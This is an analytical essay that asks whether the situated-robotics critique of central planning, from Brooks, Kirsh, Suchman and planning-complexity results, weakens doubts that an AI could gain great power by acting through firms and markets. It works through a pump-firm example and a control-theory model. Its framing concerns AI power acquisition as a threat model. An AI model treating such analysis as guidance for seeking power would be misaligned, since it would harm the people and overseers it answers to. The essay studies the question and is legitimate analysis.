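# Does the situated robotics critique of central planning apply to AI acting through organizations and markets?

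## What did the roboticists claim, and what were they arguing against?

Situated robotics is an approach to building robots that took shape in the mid-1980s, mainly in the work of Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It began as a criticism of earlier robots, which built a model of their surroundings, used it to plan their actions, and then carried out the plan. Brooks argued that these robots were slow and worked only in specially prepared rooms, and that a robot does better by continually sensing the world than by reasoning from a stored description of it.

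The complaint matters outside robotics because some people doubt that an artificial intelligence (AI) could plan its way to great power. They argue that planners have failed before, and the robots are a well-known case. But such an AI would act through companies, contracts and markets, while Brooks was writing about wheeled robots in laboratories. Whether his argument applies to such an AI depends first on what he claimed.

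### Robots that modelled first and moved afterwards

Between 1966 and 1972 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors, which a large computer controlled by radio. Its builders called its surroundings "real, but contrived" in a report that Nilsson (1984) reprinted in *Shakey the Robot*. The rooms held only blocks and wedges, each painted plain red, grey or white. The floor tiles had no pattern that the camera could detect, evenly spaced fluorescent lights prevented shadows, and a strip of dark moulding marked where the walls met the floor.

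The computer represented this world as a list of statements in formal logic, 170 of them at the start of one experiment, recording which room each box was in, which rooms each door joined, and which boxes the robot could push. A program called STRIPS did the planning. For each action, it had a list of the conditions that must hold beforehand and the statements that the action would make true or false. When ordered to block a certain door with a certain box, STRIPS looked for a sequence of actions after which the model would contain the statement that the box blocks the door. It found a five-step plan before the robot moved: go to a door, go through it, go to the next door, go through that, and push the box into place.

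As Shakey worked through the list, another program, PLANEX, checked after each step whether the rest of the plan still applied. Nilsson's volume describes an experiment to test this. The researchers would put a box that the model did not contain in front of a door on the route, the vision program would measure the box and add it to the model, and PLANEX would send the robot through another room. In the retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), *Shakey*, Peter Hart, one of the builders, calls this ability to recover from errors critically important. So it is unfair to describe Shakey as a machine that obeyed an outdated plan, but its world changed little. Brooks, in *Intelligence Without Reason*, mentions a "gremlin" who would secretly move a block, usually once in a run of many hours, and the robot would register the change later, if it affected the task.

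Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart, a project of the 1970s, had a harder job because it had to get its knowledge of a cluttered space from camera images alone. Moravec (1983), in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, describes how the camera slid along a half-metre track and took nine pictures. A program picked out 30 or so distinctive patches in one picture, found them in the others, and calculated each patch's distance from how much it had shifted. The navigation program then planned a path around everything it had located, treating the one-metre-square vehicle as a circle three metres across to leave a wide margin. The Cart rolled about a metre along that path, stopped, and began again with nine new pictures. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes, a 20-metre course took about five hours, and some runs failed. According to a Carnegie Mellon University page, *Stanford Cart in 1979*, the maps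 were "barely adequate" and blunders came every few tens of metres. Brooks adds that nothing in the Cart's surroundings moved except the sun, and the shifting shadows were enough to confuse its estimate of its own position.

Giralt, Chatila and Vaisset built the third robot of this family, Hilare, in Toulouse. They gave it a laser range-finder for making maps, sonar for detecting nearby obstacles and infrared beacons for correcting the map. Brooks (1986) notes in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* that Hilare used one kind of sensor at a time and ignored the others even when they worked.

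Brooks called the common approach sense-model-plan-act, or SMPA. The robot sensed the world, built a model of it, planned within the model, and carried out the plan. He criticized these robots for running "excruciatingly slowly" even though their rooms were static and their computers were the most powerful available. Most of the computing went into perception and model-building, which left little for planning and acting. He also said their builders assumed, at least implicitly, that they could solve the problem of a static world first and move on to a changing one later, but none of them ever did.

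The slowness is as much evidence against the computers of the time as against the recipe. The Cart's machine did about a million calculations a second. Shakey's team had decided at the start to do no extensive research on vision, but Hart recalls that they had to do some because so little ready-made technology existed. By Brooks's own account, planning took little computation and vision took a lot, which is a problem for anyone who cites these robots as evidence that planning fails. The charge about static rooms seems to me more serious, though hardware was partly responsible for that too, since a machine that needs ten minutes to take in a scene cannot track a person walking through it.

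### One layer at a time

In an SMPA robot, the parts form a chain from sensors through model and planner to motors, so nothing works until every part exists. Brooks instead divided the problem by what the robot should be able to do, and built a layer for each ability that ran all the way from sensors to motors. He finished and debugged the simplest layer, then left it unchanged and added the next on top. He called this the subsumption architecture and first tried it on a robot named Allen. Allen measured distances every second with a ring of twelve sonar sensors, and most of its computing took place on a separate machine.

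The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching things. One module turns the sonar readings into a rough map of obstacles around the robot. Another treats every echo as a push away from the obstacle, with a strength that falls off as the square of the distance, and adds the pushes up:

$$F = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{u}_i}{d_i^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to obstacle $i$, $\hat{u}_i$ is the direction towards it, and the formula omits a constant of proportionality. If the total is large enough, a module called Runaway turns the robot and drives it in the direction of $F$. A separate module halts the robot whenever something is directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen found an open space and stayed there until somebody approached, and two people together could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives.

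The wander layer makes the robot move about. It produces a new random heading about every ten seconds, and a module called Avoid adds that heading to the push from the bottom layer, so the robot goes roughly where the heading points while veering around obstacles.

The explore layer sends the robot to distant places. When the robot has sat idle for a few seconds, a module starts a search for a corridor of free space and passes the resulting angle and distance to a module named Pathplan. Pathplan sends headings down to Avoid, compares them with the motion that the wheel sensors report, and stops when the robot seems close to its goal. Pathplan is a modest path planner, and Brooks himself calls it a planner. It holds a goal in memory, steers towards it and corrects for whatever the lower layers have done in the meantime, though it does not search a map for the best route. Brooks's list of future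 layers included one to build a map and plan routes from it, and another to make and execute plans for changing the world.

Two mechanisms settle conflicts between layers. Inhibition blocks a module's output. For example, the explore layer inhibits wandering while it looks for a corridor, so that the robot stays put. Suppression replaces a module's usual input with another message, as when the wander layer's command to the motors replaces Runaway's. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which either kind of block lapsed after two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, unless the upper layer kept renewing it. An upper layer that crashed or stalled therefore lost control within that time, and the layer beneath it carried on.

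Allen hit nothing in several hours of running, though Brooks concedes that the people in its way took care to move slowly. When people crossed its path, it made a detour and still reached its goal. When a sonar error put the goal behind a wall, it stopped in front of the wall until the explore layer detected that it was idle and picked a new goal. The evidence is limited to a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room, with a sonar routine in place of the stereo vision that Brooks had not finished. The results can't be compared directly with the Cart's, because the Cart had to reach a given spot by sight. Allen's runs show that a robot can behave sensibly among moving people without a full model of the room, but not whether a robot with such a model and a fast enough computer would have done better.

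### Three claims

Brooks recommends avoiding a complete central model, avoiding central control, and building up step by step while testing in the real world. A reader can accept or reject each recommendation separately.

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) sums up the advice about models as "use the world as its own model". In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he writes that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail there is to know. The trick, he says, is "to sense it appropriately and often enough". This assumes that the robot can easily look again and that what it needs to know can be sensed. Brooks also had an engineering reason for the advice, since a robot that records everything in one fixed coordinate system accumulates errors as it moves.

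The word "complete" also matters, because Brooks rejected a single full description through which all perception must pass on its way to action, not maps in general. Allen's bottom layer had its own small map of obstacles, and in 1986 Brooks listed map-making as "of crucial importance" for a robot that is to do useful work. In the abstract of *New Approaches to Robotics*, he reports that his group's recent robots had representations, plans and goals, but without the central role that earlier researchers gave them. Readers often missed this distinction. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation*, whose title is easily confused with that of Brooks's own paper, reproduces his remark that critics took him to advocate no representation at all.

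Brooks's main argument against central control was robustness. Layers that run side by side can each pursue a goal, so the robot need not decide early which goal matters most, and when one layer has no answer in time, the others still produce sensible behaviour. Modules that exchange only small messages also let a builder add processors without redesigning a shared memory. He concluded that a mobile robot needs no central control module. He admits that when behaviour emerges from many parts, it can be hard to tell which part caused a given action. Brooks also chose which layer overrides which when he wired the robot, so the central decision moved from the running machine to its designer. His advice can be compared to a market, where prices coordinate people whom nobody directs, although no designer sets a market's priorities in advance.

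The advice to build in small working steps rests partly on experience. The SMPA robots gave other researchers a framework for studying planning without a robot or any real robot data, and Brooks thought this hid the difficult parts. He refused to build artificial rooms for his robot, and thought it wrong to simplify the surroundings until the robot's models fitted them perfectly. He did use a simulator, but he gave it noisy sonar and random errors in each turn and forward movement, because he thought anything cleaner leads to incorrect control programs.

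Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared some 3.5 billion years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, which suggested to him that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can move and sense its surroundings. The inference is shaky, because how long evolution took to produce an ability does not necessarily show how hard it is to engineer. Brooks considered the alternative that symbols were the key invention and sped up everything after them. He replied that robots built on symbols had performed worse than his own, so his argument again depends on how the robots performed.

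Moravec shows how easily someone could accept some of the three without the others. He too appealed to evolution and recommended solving a moving machine's control and perception problems incrementally, yet his Cart planned from a central model at every metre. Shakey's software also had layers, and Hart says Shakey was the first robot controlled that way. But those layers were levels of command, with a planner above motor routines, whereas each of Brooks's layers, together with those beneath it, made a complete working robot.

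The doubt about AI and power is based mostly on the advice about models, and it assumes that gaining power takes a detailed plan. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh raised a different doubt early on. He granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991) that there is a limit to how far a creature without concepts can go.

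### Pengi and the photocopier

Brooks credits Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, with the observation that most of what people do all day is routine activity in a fairly benign but changing world, with little problem-solving or planning. Their program Pengi (1987) played a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, and the penguin can kick a block to crush a bee. Pengi registered things by their role in what it was doing at that moment, such as "the bee that is chasing me", and a simple circuit used this to choose the next move. It made no plans and kept no list of bees and their positions.

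Brooks centred his approach on situatedness (acting on the here and now of the world) and embodiment (having a body whose actions feed straight back into its own sensors). Pengi was situated but had no body. So the critique already extended beyond the control of bodies in 1987, though only as far as a fast game in which the screen shows nearly everything that matters.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, went further in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), which is about people. She recorded first-time users struggling to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had written a plan of each copying job into the system, which interpreted every action it could detect as a step in that plan. The users were responding to whatever the machine had just done, as they understood it, so the system's interpretation of the job could diverge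 from theirs without either side detecting it.

Suchman argued that a plan is a resource people use to prepare for action and to explain it afterwards, but that it does not determine what they do. Her example is a canoeist above rapids, who may plan the descent carefully but, once in the water, falls back on skill and responds to the current. Planning is still worthwhile because it puts the canoeist in the best position to use that skill. This position is milder than a rejection of planning. Because it concerns people at work, it is also closer than anything in Brooks to the case of an AI that has to act through an organization.

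## Does the critique apply only to low-level motor control?

Brooks thought that simple reactions to the world explain far more of intelligence than just motor control, though he was fairly careful about how much of this his robots had shown. His view conflicts with dividing the subject the way Suchman's canoeist divides the descent, with planning for the large decisions and situated control for the paddle strokes.

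### How far Brooks took it

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks concluded that explicit models of the world get in the way in "very simple level intelligence", and he had working robots to support this. He also hypothesized that representation is the wrong unit of abstraction for building the "bulkiest parts" of intelligent systems, which supposes that most of intelligence works the way those robots do. Following Agre and Chapman, he conjectured that much human activity, too, is a reflection of the world through very simple mechanisms.

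The word "bulkiest" makes H hard to use in an argument about organizations. If most of intelligence consists of moving and sensing, H could be true without covering tasks like planning a company merger. So a merger that needed a detailed model would not refute H, and H gives no reason to think that a merger can do without one.

Brooks himself raised doubts in a section on limits to growth. He did not know how many layers a designer could add before their interactions became too complex, how complex behaviour could get without central representations, or whether a fixed network of simple machines could learn. He thought only experiments could answer these questions. At the time he judged his robots closer to insects than to bacteria in intelligence, and he aimed to reach the level of a simple insect within two years.

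Brooks also allowed for a division of labour. In a passage that the historical review *Intelligence without Representation* reproduces, he wrote that traditional researchers hoped to extend their ideas to robust behaviour in more complex surroundings, while his own school hoped to extend its ideas to more sophisticated tasks. He called the approaches "somewhat complementary" and thought it worth asking whether a combination would be more powerful. Builders of hybrid robots later took up this suggestion.

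### Jigsaw puzzles and price cuts

Kirsh took Brooks to be claiming that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept means recognising a property that different things share and being able to consider whether other things have it too. Remembering a similar case, taking advice and leaving oneself a reminder all use concepts, but none of them needs a detailed model of the world. So Kirsh is defending thought in general, and even if all his objections succeed, they don't show that anyone needs a comprehensive plan.

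Kirsh's example of an activity that the situation can control is a jigsaw puzzle. Several pieces may be playable at once, but the shapes determine whether a given piece fits a given gap. Correct placements never interfere with one another, so the player doesn't have to look out for traps or dead ends. The player also doesn't have to take in the whole shape of every piece. If five pieces seem to suit a gap, trying one reveals the corner that matters, and an expert would have looked at that corner straight away. He calls such puzzles "perceptually hard but intellectually simple".

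He concludes that a creature can rely on its situation only if it can perceive enough cues from where it stands and the actions those cues suggest do no irreversible harm later. It then need not imagine alternatives, because it can recover from a poor move by continuing from its new position or going back. Brooks's robots worked under such conditions. When a sonar error gave the robot Allen a goal it could not reach, it lost only a little time.

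Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that fail this test, because the creature has to get what it needs to know from reasoning or memory:

- activities that involve other agents, since the creature will often have to predict what they do;
- responses to things beyond the reach of its senses, such as precautions against a future danger;
- activities that call for an objective view of the situation, such as following a new recipe, taking advice, or adapting a strategy that worked somewhere else;
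- problem solving, such as working out how many sheets of paper will wrap a parcel;
- creative activities that no stimulus prompts, which include much of our use of language.

Tasks that require foresight are not rare. Even making tea for guests takes some thinking ahead about how many cups are needed and whether the loaded tray can be carried safely to the parlour, although pouring and stirring can rely on something like a robot's reflexes.

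Suppose a small maker of garden pumps is considering cutting its prices to win customers from a larger rival. Part of the firm's work passes Kirsh's test easily. The storekeeper who reorders seals whenever the bin runs low needs no forecast, because the storekeeper can see how many are left and an extra box does no harm.

The price cut meets none of the test's conditions. Its result depends on whether the rival matches the new price or ignores it, and the rival will decide partly by guessing why the firm made the cut. The firm has to pay for the cut with cash it will need in spring, when the bank reviews its loan, and nothing it can observe in autumn shows how that review will go. A lawyer's advice about selling below cost applies to firms in general, so somebody has to work out what it means for this pump. Fitting the extra orders into the factory's machines and shifts is a larger version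 of the parcel-wrapping problem. Someone also has to write to the customers, and they can't read the wording off any cue in their surroundings. The firm can restore the old price within minutes, but its customers will remember the lower one.

The firm could make its problem more like a jigsaw by cutting the price in one town first. The trial would provide evidence about its customers but less about its rival, which can also watch the trial and may wait to respond until the firm has committed itself.

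Kirsh's entry about other agents is too broad. Pengi dealt with hostile bees and Allen with people who walked in front of it, and neither made the kind of prediction Kirsh has in mind. A reactive rule can even work between firms. A shop that matches any price it sees needs no model of its rivals, and rivals who know the rule have less reason to start a price war. But someone had to understand in advance why the rule would deter them.

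Kirsh's best argument about foresight concerns what he calls strategic environments, where the effect of an action often depends on how others interpret it. An agent there has to consider how others would interpret each action it might take. Its sensors can show how they reacted to its past actions, but not how they would react to actions it has not taken.

Kirsh also disputes that thinking is too slow to guide action. A speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, and concepts must be involved in that choice somehow. The pump firm has weeks to decide, so Brooks's objection about speed is even weaker for the firm than for laboratory robots.

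The philosopher Andy Clark, whose work is sympathetic to the idea that minds depend on bodies, came to a similar view about representation in 1999. In a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, he expected more evidence of inner models as tasks become concerned with "the distal, abstract and non-existent". Work in organizations and markets includes such tasks, like preparing for next spring's loan review or predicting a rival's reaction to an offer that nobody has made.

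### Does an agent need a body?

The discussion so far leaves open whether the critique is specific to robots. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni (1993) replied to Brooks that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for researchers who want to study complete agents in real-world environments. He proposed using operating systems and databases instead, because experiments there cost less, need less expertise, and avoid the difficulties of seeing and moving, which he thought were drawing attention away from the central problems of AI. His group at the University of Washington was building a "softbot", a software robot that worked in the UNIX operating system. Building it led the group to study planning with incomplete information and the mixing of planning with execution.

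Etzioni kept Brooks's requirement that an agent act in a real environment but dropped the requirement that it have a body. An operating system is real in the sense that mattered to Brooks, because nobody builds it to suit the agent. It is also forgiving, since a command usually returns a result or an error at once and the agent can often try again. A softbot that copes there has passed a fair test of acting on incomplete knowledge, but it has learned little about rivals or about mistakes whose harm appears a year later.

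Brooks himself treats situatedness and embodiment as separate properties. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) repeats his 1991 definitions and gives an example of each combination. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers has neither property. A robot that is thrown into the air and moves its limbs to stop itself spinning is embodied but not situated. One of his company's warehouse robots, which avoids people and yields when somebody grabs it, is both. A robot with a face and a voice that holds an appropriate conversation is situated but "not really embodied", because it doesn't physically interact with its surroundings.

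An AI that negotiates by email resembles the talking face. Whether it is even situated depends on what information its company gives it. Brooks's definition requires an agent to deal with the here and now rather than with abstract descriptions. An AI that reads last quarter's accounts is working from someone else's description, while one that watches orders arrive comes closer to meeting the definition.

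The strongest evidence that intelligence doesn't need a body comes from language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by predicting the next word. In 1990, Brooks held that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. In his September 2025 post *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he admits that language models became fluent, and good at answering general questions, without direct experience of anything except language. He says this astonished most researchers, including him.

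He does not expect robot hands to follow the same path, because he still thinks dexterity depends on the body, even though fluent language turned out not to. Companies are training humanoid robots on videos of people's hands, which record motion but not touch or force. He adds that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded with the help of input processing that engineers designed for the purpose, and he sees nothing comparable for touch.

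Brooks questions whether language models' answers are true. In the scorecard, he writes that they give something that sounds like an answer, and he predicts that useful ones will sit inside a lot of machinery that keeps them "boxed in". He recalls asking ChatGPT how to turn freshly compiled code into a running program on a new Apple chip. It gave him detailed instructions for library calls whose names looked right, but the linker (the tool that joins a program to its libraries) reported that they did not exist. He praises the past year's coding assistants as real progress in a narrow field.

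The linker corrected a wrong belief immediately and without causing harm, which is the kind of correction Brooks wanted the world to provide. The pump firm has no such check. If a language model invents a fact about the rival's finances, the firm may find out only after it has cut its prices.

### Models or central control?

Part of the dispute has been about what the word "symbol" means. In *Situated Action* (1993), Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defended the older view, which Simon helped found, that intelligence works by manipulating symbols. They argued that existing symbolic systems already performed well in demanding, changing environments, and that the programs the situated school admired were themselves symbolic. Pengi's "the bee that is chasing me", for example, is a symbol in their sense because it stands for something in the world. To the extent that such programs did lack symbols,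 Vera and Simon doubted that anyone could extend them to complex tasks.

Several replies appeared in the same journal. James Greeno and Joyce Moore wanted to reserve the word "symbol" for structures that somebody or something interprets as standing for something else, which would exclude much of what passes between perception and action. Agre objected that Vera and Simon had translated everyone else's position into their own vocabulary, so that no finding could count against theirs. Suchman replied that she had been writing about how people organise and account for their activity, not proposing a mechanism inside their heads.

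Agre's complaint seems fair. If any internal state that tracks something in the world counts as a symbol, then Vera and Simon have defended very little, since nobody had proposed a robot without internal states. But their doubt about complex tasks does not depend on how "symbol" is defined, and the replies do little to answer it. Kirsh has a similar doubt, and the pump firm illustrates both.

In *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (2007), the philosopher Vincent Müller thinks that the dispute over representation misses what is distinctive in Brooks's approach. Of the features Brooks claimed for it, having a body and a situation can't set his robots apart, because any robot has both unless it is a simulation or permanently still. Müller also finds that Brooks rejects only central representation, since Brooks's robot Toto built a map as it wandered and tracked its position on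 it. For Müller, what remains is the advice to start with complete agents and build them without a central controller.

This reading has two weak spots. Müller holds that anything with a body is situated and anything situated has a body, which Brooks's four examples contradict. He also cites Etzioni's softbots as agents that lack models and central control, although Etzioni describes his softbot as a vehicle for research on planning. Neither objection defeats the main point. If Müller is right, the critique is more about how a system is organized than whether it has a body, so it could also apply to companies and armies, which have central controllers too.

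One recent failure fits Müller's reading well, although it involved robots. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis blocked many junctions. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and some answers came late. Brooks takes the requests to be calls to human staff and concludes that Waymo had too few people on duty. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively".

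The cars waited because they had referred a local decision to a centre that could not keep up, not because of a fault in their steering or vision. Brooks treats the episode as a common kind of engineering failure and draws no lesson from it about central control. A company whose branch managers must ask head office before giving a refund could fail in the same way on a busy day.

Kirsh also objects to the fixed priority order of Brooks's layers, which he compares to a creature that opens the refrigerator and lets its strongest want choose. This works for hunger and thirst, but not for choosing between a dull breakfast now and a voucher for a five-course lunch, because taste, comfort and diet all count and none of them always comes first. Likewise, no fixed ranking of cash, market share and reputation will give the pump firm sensible answers every time, so some process has to weigh them together.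 A board of directors can do that as well as a single mind can.

### What Brooks now says about models and offices

In his recent scorecard, Brooks calls the hope that world models will help language models and robots "probably reasonable". He objects that people use the term to mean different things, and that it makes no sense to spend tens of millions of dollars extracting a model from a video game whose source code already contains one. He also says that a machine that cares for vulnerable people will need to know what has stayed the same since yesterday and what is likely to change tomorrow. The machine cannot learn all of that by looking at the room. Brooks had always allowed partial models, so these views do not reverse his position, but they put him closer to Kirsh than his slogans suggest.

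Brooks is also sceptical that AI will soon replace office workers, but his reasons differ from those of the robotics critique. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, even though copies cost nothing, because people wait to see how others fare or do not want to change how they work. Linux, the free operating system, began in 1991, and by his account Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Technologies have taken more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy.

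This argument rests on the history of adoption. It applies to an AI whose plans require thousands of firms to reorganise, but much less to one that buys, sells and hires through existing channels. It also assumes that adoption will continue at its past pace. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people always think their own time is different, and offered no measurements.

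### Which claims need a body?

Some of Brooks's reasons for avoiding a complete central model depend on having a body. A company's software does not have to spend most of its computing on vision, and it does not lose track of its position as it moves. His other reason, that an agent can simply look at the world again, holds for some of what an organization needs to know, such as the stock in a bin, but not for other people's intentions. His advice therefore applies to only some of an organization's work. Kirsh's test identifies that work better than a division between physical and mental tasks does, because a storekeeper can rely on cues while a robot that has to arrange a tea tray can't.

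The case against central control also applies to systems without bodies, because referring every decision to one place causes delay and overload. The robots add little to this case, though, because the robot Allen had only a handful of behaviours to reconcile, while organizations have to reconcile aims that nobody has ranked. Any serious evidence on whether the critique applies to organizations will have to come from organizations.

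Only part of Brooks's case for building up step by step depends on having a body. He wanted machines to master moving and sensing before they attempted reasoning, and language models are strong evidence against that order. His advice to test each step in the real world also applies to systems without bodies, as Etzioni's softbot showed. It requires steps small enough that a failure is survivable, and results that arrive in time to guide the next step. A firm can often meet both conditions when it changes a product, but it usually gets only one chance when it signs a ten-year lease or takes on a larger rival.

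## When does acting from a model fail?

A brittle plan fails badly when the world differs slightly from what the planner assumed. Brooks found brittleness in robots that had slow computers and weak cameras, so we cannot tell from them how much of it came from planning and how much from the equipment. A calculation with one changing quantity avoids this problem because it involves no equipment.

### A planner that looks only sometimes

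Suppose a planner wants to hold a quantity $x$ at zero. It might be a ship's distance from its course, or the gap between a bank's cash and the cash it needs. At each step the quantity follows the rule

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$$

where $u$ is the planner's correction and $w$ is a random shock with an average of zero and a variance of 1, so that a typical shock has size 1. The number $a$ determines what happens to a deviation that nobody corrects. If $a$ is 0.9, the deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step, much as a warm room cools towards the temperature outside. If $a$ is 1.1, it grows by a tenth, as when withdrawals from a bank frighten other customers into withdrawing.

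When the planner looks, it sees $x$ exactly and sets $u = -a\,x$, which cancels everything except the next shock. It now expects $x$ to be zero, so its plan is to do nothing more until it looks again. Engineers call this acting in open loop; in closed loop the planner keeps correcting by what it observes. Every shock that arrives while the planner isn't looking gets multiplied by $a$ at each later step. The variances of independent shocks add up, so $j$ steps after a look the variance of $x$ is

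$$1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2(j-1)} = \frac{a^{2j}-1}{a^2-1}$$

and the typical error is its square root. (When $a$ is exactly 1, the sum is simply $j$.)

| | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.9$ | 1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| $a = 1$ | 1 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| $a = 1.1$ | 1 | 5.2 | 256 |

This planner knows $a$ exactly and makes no mistakes. With $a = 0.9$, it could stop observing altogether and its typical error would never exceed about 2.3. With $a = 1.1$, its estimate would be useless after fifty steps without observation, even though its model is just as good.

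Suppose the planner's model is wrong about the most important fact in its world, which is whether deviations grow or die away. It believes that $a$ is 0.6, so that they die away, when $a$ is really 1.1 and they grow. It corrects by $0.6x$ and leaves $0.5x$ behind. If it looks at every step, the variance $V$ settles where $V = 0.25V + 1$, which is about 1.33. The typical error is then about 1.15, only slightly more than the 1 that a planner with a perfect model would have.

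The same mistake does more harm if the planner looks less often, because the half of the deviation it fails to correct grows until the next look. After eight steps the remainder is 97 per cent of the original deviation, and after nine it is 107 per cent. A planner that looks every nine steps therefore tends to start each round further from zero than the last, and its error grows without limit. With the right value of $a$, its typical error would be about 4.7.

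In general, if the planner believes the number is $\hat{a}$, its error stays bounded only when

$$|a - \hat{a}|\;a^{\,j-1} < 1$$

When $a = 1.1$, a planner that observes the state at every step keeps control if its estimate of $a$ is between 0.1 and 2.1. A planner that observes every ten steps needs an estimate within about 0.42 of the true value. At fifty steps the margin is less than 0.01, so a planner that estimates 1.09 eventually loses control. Such a planner is brittle, meaning a small error in its estimate makes it fail, because deviations grow between infrequent observations.

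Brooks's advice to sense the world "often enough" holds up well here, since frequent sensing makes up for a poor model. But even a planner that senses the world at every step needs some number to decide how strongly to act, so it still needs a model, though a very crude one is enough.

### The four conditions

Kirsh argued that a creature can rely on its surroundings only if they offer enough cues and its mistakes do no lasting harm, and that other agents often force it to predict. Together with the example, his limits suggest four questions to ask of any case:

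- How fast does the world change, compared with the cycle of observing and acting?
- How soon and how cheaply do results show?
- Can a wrong step be undone?
- Do others respond to the action?

A planner's speed should be measured by how many times the world changes between its observations, not by how many minutes pass. With $a = 1.1$, halving the interval from fifty steps to twenty-five cuts the typical error from 256 to about 24. A faster computer would have helped the Stanford Cart in this way, and robots that replan before the old plan runs out depend on the same effect. An AI that reads sales reports within seconds has the same advantage over a committee that meets monthly, provided the reports are fresh.

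Quick reactions can do harm when reports are stale. Suppose each reading is one step old, but the planner treats it as current and applies the full correction of 1.1 times what it sees. It then corrects deviations it has already dealt with, and the swings in $x$ grow without limit. A planner that uses its model to estimate the current $x$ from the old reading and its own last correction keeps the typical error at about 1.5. Delay is therefore a reason to have a model, but it also limits what a model can do. With readings nine steps old, even a perfect model leaves a typical error of about 5, however often the planner looks. Cost has a similar effect, since a planner that has to pay for an audit or a market trial will look less often.

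So far the planner could push as hard as it liked, so it could correct any error. Suppose it can push by at most 3 units a step. Once $x$ passes 30 in either direction, the deviation grows by more than 3 a step, and only a lucky run of shocks can bring it back. A planner that looks after ten steps will usually find an error of about 5, which it can still correct. If the shocks follow a bell curve, one that looks after fifty steps will find $x$ beyond 30 one way or the other about nine times in ten. Looking often doesn't protect against a single step that can't be undone, such as signing a ten-year lease.

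Other agents can cause larger errors than the shocks in the example, which have no purpose and so partly cancel out. If an opponent always pushes $x$ one unit in the harmful direction, the error is about 16 instead of 5 after ten steps without a look, and about 1,160 instead of 256 after fifty. If the planner looks at every step, the opponent can never move $x$ by more than 1.

An opponent can also change the rule itself. If a firm estimates how customers and rivals behave while its prices are steady, the estimate may stop being true once the firm acts on it. Similarly, a profitable trading strategy can stop working when other traders copy it. A firm that merely reacts is also vulnerable because, as Kirsh pointed out, it learns of each response only after it has happened.

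Two of the four conditions, fast change and an opponent who can exploit an old plan, make it dangerous to trust such a plan. The other two, late results and irreversible steps, make it dangerous to act without a model.

### Searching for a plan

In the example, the planner finds the best correction with one multiplication. Most planning involves searching through possible sequences of actions, which can take too long even when the model is perfect and nothing changes during the search. David Chapman, who built Pengi with Agre, was among the researchers who showed in the late 1980s and early 1990s that general-purpose planning is computationally intractable.

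Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a simplified form of the planning that Shakey's software did, in which the model is a list of statements that are each true or false. He proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete in general. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Shakey's model once held 170 statements, which allow about $10^{51}$ combinations of true and false. Bylander (1991), in *Complexity Results for Planning*, had already shown that the problem is just as hard even when each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

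Much of the difficulty of planning comes from actions that undo one another's work. If actions can make statements true but never false, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is probably easier but still intractable as far as anyone knows. If actions also never require a statement to be false, planning becomes easy. No step can interfere with another, so the planner can take every available action until it reaches the goal or no action changes anything. Kirsh's jigsaw is easy for much the same reason. A firm's plans are seldom like that, because cash spent on one project is not available for the next.

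These results support Brooks less than they might seem to. They describe the worst case, and Shakey easily found its five-step plan to block a door. Reacting does not avoid the difficulty either. If only one long sequence of actions reaches the goal and no cue along the way points to it, a reactive agent has to find the sequence by luck, or its designer has to find it beforehand. The results do show that more detail in the model can make a planner worse. Every statement added to the list can double the number of combinations, and the planner does not observe the world while it searches. A planner that takes ten time steps to choose a correction acts on a reading ten steps old.

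### Is every good controller a model?

Before Brooks built his robots, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove the opposing theory, that controlling something requires modelling it, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their setup, a system and a regulator jointly determine an outcome, and the regulator succeeds to the extent that the outcomes have low entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

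The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to a given state of the system with an action leading to one outcome, and sometimes with an action leading to another. Outcomes would be less scattered if it always chose whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without doing worse. Its action then depends only on the state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call any such regulator a model of the system.

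Conant and Ashby admitted that other regulators might do equally well without being models, though these would be "unnecessarily complex". John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* raises two more serious objections. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, so it has nothing to work out. And its definition of "model" is so weak that a regulator would qualify if it copied the state to its output, or even if it did the same thing in every state. By this standard Allen's bottom layer is a model of its surroundings, since its push depends only on where the obstacles are, so Brooks could accept the theorem without changing his robots.

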